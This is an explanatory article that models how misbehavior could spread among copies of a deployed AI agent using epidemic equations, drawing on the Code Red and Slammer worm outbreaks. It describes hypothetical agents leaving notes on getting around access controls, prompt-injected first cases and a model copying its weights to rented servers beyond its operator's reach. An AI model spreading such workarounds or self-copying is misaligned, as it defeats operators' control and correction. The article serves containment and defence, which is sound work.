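# How misbehavior could spread among copied AI agents: lessons from internet worm outbreaks

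## What can spread among copied agents, and the equations for it

An AI agent is an AI model that runs in a loop with tools, so it can take actions as well as answer questions. A coding agent, for example, reads a bug report, edits a file, runs the tests, looks at the result and decides what to do next. Companies usually run more than one agent, and a single model can power thousands at once. These copies share the model's weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine its behavior) and often its prompts and tools, so a weakness in one copy is likely to exist in the others. If one copy of a widely deployed agent misbehaves, how soon could the others do the same, and what would stop them?

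Internet worm outbreaks are the closest cases that have been measured. A worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Worms spread best where many machines run the same software with the same flaw, and agents that run on the same model are in roughly the same position. Security researchers describe worm outbreaks with equations from the study of infectious disease, and these equations also apply to agents if a few terms are redefined.

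*A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) distinguishes worms from viruses, which attach themselves to files and need some action by a user to spread, but notes that the distinction is not sharp. Agents blur it further because they open files and follow instructions by themselves, so a virus may no longer need a person to act before it spreads.

Here, a copy is one running instance of an agent. It misbehaves when it takes, or sets out to take, an action that its operator has prohibited, whatever its motive. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same test to define a rogue state and applies it to a single session, meaning one agent working through one conversation or task. The model's weights stay fixed, but its context, the text it has in front of it, changes, so the same model can misbehave in one session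 while it works normally in another. An infected copy is one that misbehaves and can pass the misbehavior on.

### Common causes, contagion and self-copying

Suppose a company edits the prompt behind its customer-service agent, and the new wording accidentally tells the agent to skip the identity check on refunds. Every copy that loads the new prompt starts to make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure: many copies fail because one shared input changed, and no copy has influenced any other. If the update reaches a fraction u of the remaining copies each hour, and a share s of all copies is vulnerable to the bad wording, then the faulty fraction f follows

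df/dt = u(s − f), with the solution f = s(1 − e^(−ut)).

The curve is steepest at the start and then flattens. Shutting down one faulty copy doesn't protect the others, because the fault comes from the update, and the remedy is to withdraw that update.

Contagion follows a different pattern from the start. One copy, stuck on a task, might leave a note in a shared folder explaining how to get around an access control. Other copies read the note, follow it and leave notes of their own. New infections depend on how many copies already carry the misbehavior, so growth begins slowly and accelerates, and removing one copy early also prevents the infections it would have caused. Wu and colleagues base their account on the difference between inventing an unsafe strategy and adopting one. An agent that would hardly ever invent a prohibited shortcut may still take it when the text it receives presents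 the shortcut as established work.

Self-copying means that a model installs and runs its own weights on a new machine. A model with access to a cloud account might, for example, rent a server, transfer its weights and start itself there. The existing copies stay as they were, and the total number of copies grows. If M is the number of such runaway instances, b the number of new ones that each starts per hour, γ the fraction that defenders shut down per hour, and H the number of machines that could host one, a simple equation is

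dM/dt = bM(1 − M/H) − γM.

This equation has the same form as the one for contagion below, but its ceiling is the number of machines with suitable hardware and weak defenses, not the number of copies the company has deployed. Correcting the prompt in the official product would also not affect an instance running on somebody else's server. Self-copying is the closest to a classic worm of everything that could go wrong among copied agents, because the program itself moves.

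Real failures can combine these mechanisms. Shared weights may leave every copy open to the same bad instruction, which is a common cause, while messages between copies spread it. The mechanisms are also easy to confuse after the fact. Wu and colleagues discuss reports of agents that converged on one unauthorized message board, and point out that hidden communication, common task inputs or independent discovery could explain the convergence. Investigators can't tell which explanation is right from the number of misbehaving copies alone. They need to know when each copy changed and what it had read beforehand.

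Contagion also needs a first case, which can come from a prompt injection (text planted by an attacker) or an ordinary error during legitimate work. If each decision independently has a small chance p of going wrong in a way that could spread, the chance of at least one such failure in m decisions is 1 − (1 − p)^m. For example, if 10,000 copies each make 100 decisions an hour and p is one in a million, the chance of at least one such failure in the first hour is 63 percent. Wu and colleagues give a more general version of this formula and warn that shared prompts and model versions can make such failures cluster, in which case the independence assumption is a poor guide.

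### Spread with no cleanup

The simplest model of contagion is the SI (susceptible-infected) model, in which copies that become infected stay infected. The susceptible share s is the fraction of copies that exposure could infect. The contact rate c is the number of other copies that one infected copy reaches per hour, and the adoption probability q is the chance that a susceptible copy becomes infected when reached. The infection rate β = cq is the number of new infections each infected copy would cause per hour if every copy it reached were susceptible.

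Let i be the fraction of all copies that carry the infection at a given moment. Each infected copy reaches c others per hour. Of those, a fraction s − i is susceptible and still clean, and a fraction q of these adopts the misbehavior. Adding up over all infected copies gives

di/dt = βi(s − i).

While i is tiny, s − i is almost equal to s, and the infection grows exponentially at the rate βs. As clean copies run out, more and more contacts land on copies that already carry the infection, and growth slows. If i₀ is the fraction infected at the start, the exact solution is

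i(t) = s / (1 + (s/i₀ − 1)e^(−βst)).

This S-shaped curve is the logistic curve. Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) derived it again in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time* for a worm that picks its targets at random. They used a single constant, K, for the number of vulnerable machines that one infected machine can initially find and compromise per hour. K equals βs in the notation here.

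If one of 10,000 susceptible copies is infected at the start and β is 1 per hour, the doubling time is ln 2 divided by the growth rate, or about 42 minutes. After 4.6 hours the infection has reached 100 copies, which an operator might easily overlook among 10,000. It reaches 1,000 copies at 7.0 hours, half the population at about 9.2 hours and 9,000 copies at 11.4 hours, so reaching the first 1% takes half as long as reaching 50%.

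The time to the halfway point grows much more slowly than the population. With 10 million copies instead of 10,000 and the same β, the halfway point comes after 16.1 hours, because a thousandfold increase adds only about ten doublings. Staniford and colleagues noted that, for a given K, the speed does not depend on the number of machines. But K itself may depend on that number, since a worm that tries addresses at random finds victims more often when more machines are vulnerable. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (Pastor-Satorras, Castellano and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes populations in which each member's number of contacts stays constant as the population grows from those in which it rises. Both kinds are plausible for agents. A copy that messages four fixed teammates has the same c in a deployment of any size, whereas a copy that posts to a board read by every other copy has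 a c that rises with the size of the deployment.

### Cleanup, and whether it lasts

Operators do not usually leave infected copies running. The removal rate γ is the fraction of infected copies that somebody cleans, patches or shuts down per hour, so an infected copy stays infected for 1/γ hours on average. Early growth then has the rate

r = βs − γ,

and the doubling time is ln 2 divided by r. If γ is larger than βs, r is negative and the infection shrinks from the beginning.

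The same comparison, written as a ratio, gives the reproduction number:

R0 = βs/γ.

R0 is the number of infections that one infected copy causes over its infectious life, when nearly all the susceptible copies are still uninfected. An outbreak can grow only if R0 is above 1. Wu and colleagues define the corresponding quantity for agents as the expected number of handoffs during a rogue state's lifetime, multiplied by the chance of adoption. In a handoff, one agent passes unfinished work to another, along with a record of what it has done so far. For systems that mix several model families, they replace the single number with a table of how many agents of each type one infected agent of each type infects. R0 is then the table's largest eigenvalue, which is the factor by which infections grow each generation.

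R0 determines whether an outbreak can take off and how far it could go, but the time available to respond depends on the growth rate r. With β at 1 per hour and γ at 0.5, R0 is 2 and the number of infected agents doubles every 1.4 hours. If both rates are a hundred times smaller, R0 is still 2, but doubling takes almost six days, which gives people time to discuss a response.

Even when R0 is above 1, an infection can die out by chance while few members carry it, as Pastor-Satorras and colleagues stress. If the rates are constant, an infection that starts with a single case dies out this way with probability 1/R0, which is one half when R0 is 2. With five independent starting cases at the same R0, the probability that all five die out is about 3 percent. A month without an outbreak is therefore weak evidence that a system's R0 is below 1.

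What happens after the early phase depends on whether a cleaned copy can catch the same thing again. In the SIR model it cannot. The R stands for "recovered" or "removed", and the model goes back to Kermack and McKendrick (1927), in *A Contribution to the Mathematical Theory of Epidemics*. Working at the laboratory of the Royal College of Physicians in Edinburgh, they wanted to know whether an epidemic ends only when no susceptible people remain. Let x be the fraction of copies that are susceptible and still clean, and z the fraction that operators have removed or made immune. Their equations for constant rates, in the present notation, are

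dx/dt = −βxi

di/dt = βxi − γi

dz/dt = γi.

The middle line shows that the number of infected copies rises only while βx is greater than γ, that is, while x is above γ/β. Once x falls below that threshold, an infected copy is more likely to be removed than to infect another, so the outbreak declines even though susceptible copies remain.

The final size follows in two steps. Dividing the first equation by the third gives dx/dz = −(β/γ)x, so x falls exponentially as z rises: x = s·e^(−βz/γ). At the end nobody is infected, so every susceptible copy has either escaped or ended up in z. If p is the share of susceptible copies that caught the infection at some point, then

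1 − p = e^(−R0·p).

For R0 = 2 the solution is about 0.80. (A quick check: 1 − 0.8 is 0.2, and e^(−1.6) is 0.202.)

With γ = 0.5 per hour, the infection in the running example spreads more slowly than in the SI model and doesn't reach every copy. The number of infected copies peaks at about 1,530 after about 18 hours. By the end, nearly 8,000 copies have been infected and about 2,000 have escaped. The number of clean copies falls well below the threshold of 5,000 because copies that are still infected at the peak go on infecting others while the total number infected falls. For populations only slightly above the threshold, Kermack and McKendrick found that the epidemic infects about twice the excess. If 5,500 of the 10,000 copies were susceptible, 500 more than the threshold, the infection would reach roughly 1,000.

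The SIS model covers the other possibility, in which a cleaned copy becomes susceptible again at once. Its equation is

di/dt = βi(s − i) − γi.

This is again a logistic curve, with growth rate r and a lower ceiling. Setting di/dt to zero gives the long-run level

i* = s − γ/β = s(1 − 1/R0),

provided that R0 is above 1. In the example the level is 50 percent. The infection reaches 2,500 copies after about 17 hours and then levels off at 5,000. At that point operators clean 2,500 copies every hour and 2,500 others become infected in the same hour. Their effort per infected copy is exactly what it was in the SIR case, and it never ends the outbreak.

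Jeffrey Kephart and Steve White, two IBM researchers, applied this kind of model to computer viruses in 1991, and *Threshold Conditions for Arbitrary Cascade Models on Arbitrary Networks* credits them as among the first to do so. Van Mieghem, Omic and Kooij (2008), in *Virus Spread in Networks*, describe Kephart and White's model as a large network in which every machine has the same number of neighbors, infected machines recover at a constant rate, and recovered machines can catch the virus again. They also observe that its solution is the logistic curve that Pierre-François Verhulst introduced for population growth in 1838. The long-run level of infection is not strictly permanent, because in any finite population every machine will eventually be clear at the same time by chance, and the infection cannot then return by itself. But Van Mieghem and colleagues estimate that in a large, well-connected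 network far above the threshold, this would take so long that it never happens in practice.

The results for 10,000 copies, one of them infected at the start and β = 1 per hour, compare as follows.

| | SI: no removal | SIR: removal with immunity | SIS: removal without immunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal rate γ | 0 | 0.5 per hour | 0.5 per hour |
| Early doubling time | 42 minutes | 83 minutes | 83 minutes |
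| R0 | no finite value | 2 | 2 |
| Midway | 5,000 infected after 9.2 hours | peak of about 1,530 infected at once, after about 18 hours | 2,500 infected after about 17 hours |
| Long run | all 10,000 infected | none infected, after nearly 8,000 infections in total | 5,000 infected at any moment |

The SIR and SIS models give indistinguishable infection counts for the first few hours, because they differ in whether cleaning a copy also removes its weakness. An operator therefore can't tell from the early count alone which model the outbreak will follow.

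### From machines to copies

*Networking* (2011), a statistical physics review of communication networks, uses SIS for computers that can catch the same virus twice and SIR for computers that become immune. For agents, resetting a session fits SIS, because the new session, though cleared of the bad text, runs on the same weights and will probably react the same way if it meets that text again. Changing the prompt or the permissions so that the text no longer works fits SIR. *AgentWorm* (2026), which projects the spread of malicious messages through a large agent population, uses SIS and treats γ as the rate at which people or automated tools clean infected agents.

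The main terms translate like this:

| Worm outbreak | Outbreak among agents | Quantity involved |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Copy | the population |
| Software flaw that many machines share | Shared susceptibility, from the same weights, prompts or tools | s |
| Scan that reaches another machine | Message, shared file or handoff that reaches another copy | c |
| Attack that succeeds on a vulnerable machine | Copy that acts on what it has read | q |
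| Patch | Change to weights, prompt, tools or permissions | lowers s, and makes removal permanent |
| Wiping a machine without patching it | Resetting a session and changing nothing else | γ, with return to the susceptible state |
| Disconnecting a machine | Revoking a copy's access to tools, accounts or channels | raises γ or lowers c |

Two outbreaks can grow at the same rate even if one involves far more contact attempts than the other. A worm that tries 100,000 random addresses an hour, of which one in 100,000 belongs to a vulnerable machine, has βs equal to 1 per hour. So does an agent that messages two other copies an hour, if all copies are susceptible and half of those messaged go along. The agent needs few contacts, so a defense that looks for floods of unusual traffic would have little to detect.

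A software attack usually works or fails in the same way on identical machines, but an agent adopts a behavior with some probability, which can depend on the wording, the task and whatever else is in the context. This is why β is split into c and q. A company can reduce c by closing channels and q by training its model to refuse, and the two measures involve different people and have different costs.

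The patch row also leaves out a difference. In the basic SIR model, only infected copies become immune, one at a time. A company that hosts all copies of its agent could instead change the shared prompt for every copy within minutes, including those not yet exposed. This is the common-cause mechanism from the refund example, used here by the defender. In the equations, it is a sudden drop in s. In the example with 10,000 copies, making slightly more than half of them immune at the outset would push R0 below 1.

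None of the three models includes the possibility that infectious text outlives the copy that wrote it. If an infectious note stays in a shared folder, resetting every copy brings the number infected to zero, but the next copy to open the folder may restart the outbreak. An operator who follows the SIS equation alone would count that as an unrelated new case.

### What the equations assume

All these models assume random mixing, meaning that an infected copy is equally likely to reach any other, but agents seldom work that way. Copies inside one company may often exchange files with each other and never contact copies at another, so an infection can run out of new copies to reach while most of the population remains clean. Kephart and White's follow-up paper, *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence* (1993), reported that real computer viruses spread more slowly than exponential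 growth would predict, and that models in which people exchange software locally could account for the slower spread. It also reported that many known viruses never appeared in real incidents, partly because they were below the epidemic threshold.

The map of contacts can also miss routes between agents. Wu and colleagues started two supposedly separate test environments with the default settings of a public evaluation tool, and found that one could read data from the other over a shared network. They supplied the address themselves and no AI model was involved, so the test demonstrates a possible route but doesn't estimate how often agents would use it. Still, an operator who assumed that c was zero between those environments would have been wrong.

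The equations treat the rates β and γ as constants, but in practice they can change as people notice an outbreak and react, and as machines go on and off with the working day. Staniford and colleagues acknowledged that their worm model ignored patching during the spread and computers being switched off at night. Constant rates have also fallen short in early results with agents. *How Affect Propagates among LLM Agents* (2026) fitted SIR and SIS curves to alarm spreading through simulated crowds of language-model agents in an evacuation. SIR fitted worse than SIS, and neither model could match both phases of the observed curve with a single pair of rates. The fit did not improve in a version where the effects of exposure do not simply add up, as when an agent needs to see several alarmed neighbors before it reacts.

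Copies of one model share weights, but they violate the last assumption, that members are interchangeable, because they have different network positions, tasks and contexts. In the simulated outbreaks of *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a minority of agents did most of the spreading, which an average R0 can conceal. The equations also assume a fixed population, whereas an operator may start and stop thousands of copies in an hour.

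A good fit does not prove that a model's assumptions are true. Kermack and McKendrick compared their curve with weekly plague deaths in Bombay in 1905 and 1906, and it fit reasonably well. They then listed five assumptions they had made, wrote that none strictly held, and told readers not to infer the actual rates from the fit.

Most of these values are unknown for agents. Wu and colleagues write that measuring contact rates, removal rates and R0, among other quantities, would require experiments on instrumented clusters of agents, which they had not run. Measuring how often a single agent adopts a bad instruction gives an estimate of something close to q, but without c and γ, even a very high q does not show whether an outbreak would grow. For example, if agents adopt every bad instruction they receive, but each hands work to another copy only once on average while infectious, the outbreak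 is exactly at the threshold for growth.

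## Code Red, 2001: the growth curve and slow patching

On July 19, 2001, the Code Red worm infected about 359,000 machines in less than fourteen hours, although a patch for the flaw it used had been available for more than three weeks. Researchers recorded the outbreak in enough detail to test the equations above. They then checked the infected machines for another month to see when owners patched them.

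### From the first version to Code Red II

On June 18, 2001, the security company eEye published details of a flaw in IIS, Microsoft's web server software, that let an outsider run code on the server. Microsoft released a patch on June 26 (Moore, Shannon and claffy, *Code-Red*, 2002).

The first version of the worm appeared on July 12. It generated lists of random internet addresses and tried to infect the machine at each one. But its author had given the random number generator a fixed starting value, so every copy worked through the same lists in the same order. Each new copy started with addresses that earlier copies had already tried, and added almost nothing to the spread. Staniford and colleagues describe the growth as linear, with infections rising at a steady rate. Rebooting a machine removed the worm, which lived only in memory, but left the flaw in place, so the machine could be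 infected again, as in the SIS model.

At about 10:00 UTC on July 19 a second version began to spread. It was nearly identical to the first, but its random numbers had a different starting point on each machine, so the copies no longer duplicated each other's work. At the peak it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

The outbreak ended because of a schedule the worm's author had built in, not because defenders stopped it. The worm spread from the 1st to the 19th of each month, flooded a White House web address with traffic from the 20th to the 28th, and then lay dormant. Infected machines therefore stopped looking for victims at midnight UTC, at the start of the 20th. The flood did little harm because, as Moore and Shannon point out in *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (2001), the worm aimed at one fixed numerical address and was easy to sidestep.

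Some infected machines had wrong clocks and went on spreading the worm after July 20. According to Staniford and colleagues, the worm survived on these machines until August 1, when its schedule allowed it to spread everywhere again. It reached about 275,000 addresses by the end of that day.

On August 4 an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began exploiting the same flaw. It aimed half of its attempts at addresses in the infected machine's own block of 16.8 million, three-eighths at addresses in the machine's smaller block of 65,536, and the rest at random addresses across the internet. Neighboring machines often run the same software, so a nearby address was more likely to be vulnerable than a random one. Code Red II also survived a reboot and left a back door for intruders. CAIDA, the San Diego internet measurement group where Moore and Shannon worked, therefore told owners that they had to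 patch the machine and then remove the worm as a separate step. Code Red II shut itself down on October 1, as its author had intended, while the original Code Red kept returning every month.

### Counting infections from unused addresses

Nobody could inspect every web server, so the CAIDA researchers watched addresses that no machine was using. A legitimate visitor has no reason to contact an unused address, but a worm that picks addresses at random is as likely to hit it as any other. The researchers monitored a block at the University of California, San Diego, that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses, and two much smaller blocks at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory. They counted a machine as infected once it had sent web connection requests to at least two unused addresses.

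The size of the monitored block determines how soon an infection becomes visible. If an infected machine tries 358 addresses a minute, it will hit the San Diego block after 43 seconds on average, but the two Berkeley blocks together only after about an hour and a half. Counts from small blocks therefore lag behind the outbreak. Zou, Gao and colleagues (2003), in *Monitoring and Early Warning for Internet Worms*, worked out a correction. Let C be the number of infected machines seen so far, ΔC the number seen for the first time in the next interval, and P the chance that an infected machine hits the monitored block during one interval. The true number infected is then approximately

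C + ΔC/P.

When P is small, the division also magnifies random errors in ΔC, so a small monitor gives a noisy estimate even after correction.

The San Diego record has a gap that began when new infections were near their peak, so it is not known how long the rate of 2,000 a minute lasted. At 16:30 UTC somebody installed a filter on a campus router to relieve congestion from the worm, and the filter cut off the main monitor. The researchers had to continue with sampled traffic records from the router.

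Addresses are also an imperfect stand-in for machines. Between August 2 and 16, Moore and colleagues saw two million infected addresses, but never more than about 143,000 active in any ten-minute period. Many internet providers gave a customer's computer a new address each time it connected, so one infected machine could be counted many times. Conversely, several machines that shared one public address were counted as one. The researchers concluded that address counts are unreliable over periods longer than a day, so the July 19 figure is still reasonably reliable. An operator who counts infected agents by session could similarly overcount them if a restarted copy receives a new identifier.

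### The infection rate of a randomly scanning worm

The internet of 2001 had 2^32 possible addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A single random attempt reaches one particular address with probability 1/2^32, and if N addresses belong to vulnerable machines, it reaches one of those with probability N/2^32. A machine that makes c attempts per hour will therefore find, early in the outbreak,

βs = cN/2^32

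vulnerable machines per hour. Here s is N/2^32, the susceptible share of all addresses, and q is 1 because the attack works on every vulnerable machine it reaches. As the worm uses up its victims, the logistic equation from the previous section takes over.

*On the performance of Internet worm scanning strategies* (Zou, Towsley and Gong, 2006) derives this formula and assumes that each machine infected with Code Red made 358 attempts a minute, or 21,480 an hour. With 359,000 vulnerable machines, about one address in 12,000 was a potential victim, so the formula gives 1.8 new infections per hour for each infected machine.

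Staniford had arrived at the same rate by fitting the curve. He posted a first version to a security mailing list less than eight hours after the worm stopped spreading, and in *Code-Red* (Staniford, 2001) described it as "late night, hasty math". For the published fit, Staniford and colleagues used the hourly number of infection attempts that reached the Chemical Abstracts Service, whose network happened to record them. They counted attempts rather than distinct addresses because the number of attempts follows the number of infected machines without delay. The best fit was a rate of 1.8 per hour.

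The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the figure of 358 attempts a minute was probably calculated from the fit. Working the formula backward from 1.8 per hour and 360,000 machines gives 357.9. The worm's design provides a better check. Each copy ran 99 scanning processes in parallel, and a process that got no reply waited 21 seconds before moving on. If every attempt had timed out, a machine would have made 283 attempts a minute and the infection rate would have been 1.4 per hour. Some replies came sooner, so the real rate should have been somewhat higher, which is consistent with the fit.

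Moore and colleagues observed a faster pace, roughly 11 probes a second, for which the formula would give 3.3 infections per hour. The outbreak grew much more slowly than that, possibly because computers repeat a connection request when they get no reply, so several probes could belong to one attempt.

Published doubling times disagree as well. A growth rate of 1.8 per hour means the number of infected machines doubled every 23 minutes. But *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), an article on a later outbreak, gives 37 minutes for Code Red, and *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* (Weaver, Staniford and colleagues) gives about 40. Neither explains the calculation. The second source also reports that each machine infected with Code Red made about six attempts a second, which would again imply a doubling time of 23 minutes if 359,000 machines were vulnerable.

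The 37 minutes may be the average time an infected machine needed to find one victim, rather than the doubling time. Moore, Shannon and claffy plotted their July 19 data against a curve with a rate of 1.6 per hour, which gives each infected machine an average of 37.5 minutes to find a victim. The infected population doubles sooner, in 26 minutes, because each victim starts scanning at once. After 37.5 minutes it has grown by a factor of about 2.7.

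| Basis | Infection rate βs, per hour | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 99 processes, each waiting 21 seconds | at least 1.4 | at most 29 minutes |
| Curve plotted by Moore and colleagues, July 19 | 1.6 | 26 minutes |
| Fit by Staniford and colleagues, July 19 | 1.8 | 23 minutes |
| Fit by Staniford and colleagues, August 1 | 0.7 | 59 minutes |
| Rate implied by a 37-minute doubling time | 1.1 | 37 minutes |

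Small differences in doubling time have large effects on an outbreak's size. Over five hours, an outbreak that doubles every 23 minutes grows by a factor of about 8,000, while one that doubles every 37 minutes grows by a factor of less than 300.

### Why the spread slowed late on July 19

On July 19, the number of attempts arriving at two monitored networks fell steadily from 20:00 UTC until the shutdown at midnight. A logistic curve cannot account for this decline, because it rises and then levels off but never falls. *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis* (Zou, Gong and Towsley, 2002) explains the decline with a "two-factor model".

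One factor is human response. People cleaned infected machines, patched clean ones, blocked the worm's traffic and unplugged cables. The two-factor model therefore extends SIR by letting clean machines become immune without being infected first. The other factor is congestion. Hundreds of thousands of machines were sending requests to random addresses, and some routers ran out of memory and restarted. As a result, each infected machine may have found new victims more slowly.

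Let x, i and z be as in the SIR model, counted here as fractions of the vulnerable machines, and let w be the fraction that owners protect before the worm arrives. The equations are

dx/dt = −β(t)xi − dw/dt

di/dt = β(t)xi − γi

dz/dt = γi

dw/dt = μx(i + z)

β(t) = β₀(1 − i)^n.

The fourth line makes protection spread rather like an infection. As the worm hits more machines, more people hear about it and patching speeds up, until few unprotected machines remain. The constant μ sets the strength of this effect. The last line lowers the infection rate as the number of infected machines rises, and n sets how sharply. Zou and colleagues used n = 3, so if half of the vulnerable machines were infected at once, each infected machine would spread the worm at an eighth of the original rate. Setting μ, γ and n to zero gives the simple logistic model.

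As in the SIR model, the number of infected machines starts to fall when x drops below γ/β. Congestion lowers β, which raises this threshold, so the decline begins while more machines are still susceptible. With the fitted values, the curve of currently infected machines follows the observed rise and fall on July 19 quite closely.

The two models also differ on how far the worm spread. Staniford and colleagues concluded that it had found nearly all the vulnerable servers a few hours before midnight. According to Zou and colleagues, it had infected only about 60 percent of the vulnerable servers online at 19:00 UTC, and countermeasures and congestion slowed its growth well before it ran short of targets. As evidence, they cite CAIDA data in which more than 150,000 of some 350,000 infected machines had stopped scanning before the worm's shutdown.

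The evidence for removal of some kind is strong, since the number of active machines could not otherwise have fallen. There is weaker evidence that congestion slowed the scanning. Zou and colleagues inferred a slowdown from reports of router trouble rather than measuring how fast individual machines scanned, and they acknowledge a dispute over whether internet routing as a whole became unstable. They also chose the parameters to match the curve, and a model with three extra parameters will nearly always fit better.

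Part of the decline may also have happened because people went home from work. In August, Moore and colleagues found that the number of active infected machines rose at about 8 a.m. local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, as office workers switched off their computers. About 44 percent of the machines infected on July 19 were in the United States, and the decline that day began at 4 p.m. Eastern time. Network monitoring can't distinguish a machine switched off for the night from a patched one, but the switched-off machine is still vulnerable the next morning.

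### How quickly owners patched

To find out what owners did after the outbreak, Moore and colleagues ran a survey from July 24 to August 28. Every day they contacted 10,000 addresses chosen at random from the 359,000 infected on July 19 and checked whether the server at each one still had the flaw.

In the first week, the share of patched servers rose by an average of 1.5 percentage points a day. The worm had already infected these machines once, and newspapers and television were warning that it would return on August 1. Even so, only 32 percent of the servers had the patch when it returned. The share then rose to 64 percent during August, as owners reacted much more to the second wave itself than to the warnings.

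| Date | Patched | Still vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| July 24 (worked back from the daily increase) | about 21% | about 79% |
| Start of the second wave, August 1 | 32% | 68% |
| After the second wave | 64% | 36% |

The pace of patching varied widely. On August 14, 60 percent of the surveyed servers in the United States had the patch, compared with 20 percent in South Korea and 13 percent in China. Among American universities and other addresses ending in .edu, 81 percent had it. Moore and colleagues blame poor communication of warnings outside English-speaking countries for the lower rates abroad.

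Many owners may not have known that the warnings applied to them. The worm attacked web servers, but most of the infected machines researchers could classify had home or small-business connections, and the daily pattern of activity suggested office desktops whose users didn't know they were running a web server. According to Moore and Shannon, the worm also reinfected many machines while their owners were installing the patch, and it infected Microsoft's own update site.

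The percentages cover only servers that answered. At some internet providers, most of the surveyed addresses timed out or refused the connection, possibly because the provider was filtering traffic, the owner had turned off the web server, or the address now belonged to someone else. Some of the apparent jump in August may therefore have come from providers blocking vulnerable machines, which removed them from the sample.

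The second wave gives two other estimates of how many vulnerable machines were left. The infection rate fell from 1.8 to 0.7 per hour while scanning speed stayed the same, which implies that fewer than 40 percent remained within reach. The peak rate of new infections fell from about 2,000 a minute in July to about 500 a minute in August, which implies that about half remained. In a logistic outbreak this peak is βsN/4 per hour, and βs is itself proportional to N, so halving N cuts the peak to a quarter. Both estimates are below the survey's 68 percent, as one would expect if owners and providers had also shielded many machines without patching them.

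The August outbreak still reached 275,000 addresses in a day. Cutting the vulnerable population roughly in half slowed the worm but fell far short of stopping it. Zou and colleagues fitted values of β₀ = 0.8 and γ = 0.05 (in the model's time units) to the July data, which gives an R0 of 16. If that is about right, owners would have had to protect around 94 percent of the vulnerable machines in advance to keep the outbreak from growing.

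### What an uninstalled fix does for agents

In the equations, a patch reduces s only by the share of machines that have it. It is unclear how many owners had installed this patch before July 19, because the survey covered only machines that the worm had infected, which were unpatched by definition. Millions of IIS servers were online, and prompt patching may have protected many of them. But enough vulnerable servers remained for a doubling time of 23 minutes, and patching after the outbreak took weeks to make a difference.

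A company that hosts every copy of its agent can avoid most of this delay. Code Red's slow patching is more likely to recur where other people control the installation: customers who have set their software to keep using an older version of a model, firms that run downloaded weights on their own servers, or developers who pasted a faulty prompt into their own code. Some of them may not know that a product they use contains an agent, just as office workers in 2001 did not know that their computers were running web servers.

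Suppose all copies of such an agent are susceptible, β is 1 per hour, and a fix spreads at the pace of patching in late July 2001. After a week, about 10 percent of the copies would have the fix. An outbreak that began then would double in size every 47 minutes, compared with every 42 minutes without the fix.

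## Slammer and Witty, 2003 and 2004: spread faster than people can respond

Code Red took most of a day to spread, which gave administrators some hours to notice and react. Eighteen months later, on Saturday, January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer (or Sapphire) infected most vulnerable machines in under ten minutes. It started shortly before 05:30 UTC, around midnight in much of the United States.

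Slammer attacked Microsoft's database software, SQL Server, and a related database engine bundled with other products. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports at least 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. The worm carried no destructive instructions, but its traffic alone disrupted Bank of America cash machines and the data-entry terminals of an emergency call center near Seattle, and airlines canceled flights.

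### One packet and no waiting

Code Red's scanning processes spent most of their time waiting for replies, because the worm had to open a connection before it could send itself. Slammer used UDP, a protocol that sends data without opening a connection first. The worm fit into a single packet of 404 bytes, about a tenth of the size of Code Red. An infected machine sent that packet to one random address after another without checking whether any attack had worked.

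Slammer's speed therefore depended on bandwidth, the amount of data a link can carry per second, and not on delay. A 100-megabit-per-second connection can carry about 31,000 such packets per second. The fastest machine Moore and colleagues observed sent 26,000 per second, and they estimated that the average during early growth was about 4,000. Code Red's average was about six.

### Checking the doubling time

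Moore and colleagues estimated that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds during the first minute, give or take a second. The random-scanning formula from the Code Red section offers a check. With 4,000 attempts per second and 75,000 vulnerable machines,

βs = 4,000 × 75,000 / 2^32 ≈ 0.070 per second,

which means a doubling time of 9.9 seconds. That is slightly outside the estimate, but 75,000 is a minimum. With 100,000 vulnerable machines the formula gives 7.4 seconds, and about 88,000 would match 8.5 exactly.

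The published doubling time of 8.5 seconds may contain the same error as Code Red's 37 minutes, in which the time to find one victim was reported as the doubling time. Moore and colleagues derived it from an estimate that each infected machine initially infected about seven others per minute, or one every 8.6 seconds. Under continuous growth, that rate gives a doubling time of 5.9 seconds. But doubling that fast would require either about 6,700 attempts per second from each machine or 125,000 vulnerable machines, so the measured scan rate fits 8.5 seconds better. By either figure, Slammer grew more than a hundred times faster than Code Red.

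Part of the uncertainty comes from a programming mistake in the worm's random number generator, which made each copy cycle through only some of the internet's addresses. Many infected machines therefore never contacted the unused addresses that researchers were watching, so nobody could count infections minute by minute. The researchers could still estimate the worm's total scanning rate, because the gaps evened out across many copies. Their best record, from an unused network at the University of Wisconsin, broke off after 2 minutes and 40 seconds, just before the peak.

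### What bent the curve

Slammer's total scanning rate peaked at more than 55 million attempts per second about three minutes after the start. At 4,000 attempts per second each, 75,000 machines would have produced 300 million. The actual rate was lower because the worm had filled the links it depended on, and some networks had failed under the load. New copies had to share bandwidth with old ones, so each additional infection added less to the total.

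A rough calculation shows how this changes the equations. Let N be the number of vulnerable machines and n the number infected, and suppose the internet can carry at most B of the worm's packets per second. Below that ceiling, growth is exponential. At the ceiling, total scanning stays at B however many machines join in, and

dn/dt = (B/2^32)(N − n).

The same equation describes a faulty update that reaches a fixed fraction of the remaining copies each hour. With B at 55 million, each uninfected machine has a 1.3 percent chance of infection each second. Slammer would then reach the ceiling after about two minutes, with roughly 14,000 machines infected, and pass 90 percent of the 75,000 machines a little before five minutes. Without a ceiling, it would have passed 90 percent in less than three minutes. Moore and colleagues found that it did so within ten minutes, which is consistent with the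 calculation.

Real links filled up at different times, so a single ceiling is a simplification. *Coupled Kermack-McKendrick models for randomly scanning and bandwidth-saturating internet worms* gives a fuller model, in which network limits lower each infected machine's effective scanning rate. The model reproduces Slammer's measured total well. Saturation also makes cleanup less useful while it lasts. If ten infected machines share a full link, disconnecting one mostly frees bandwidth for the other nine.

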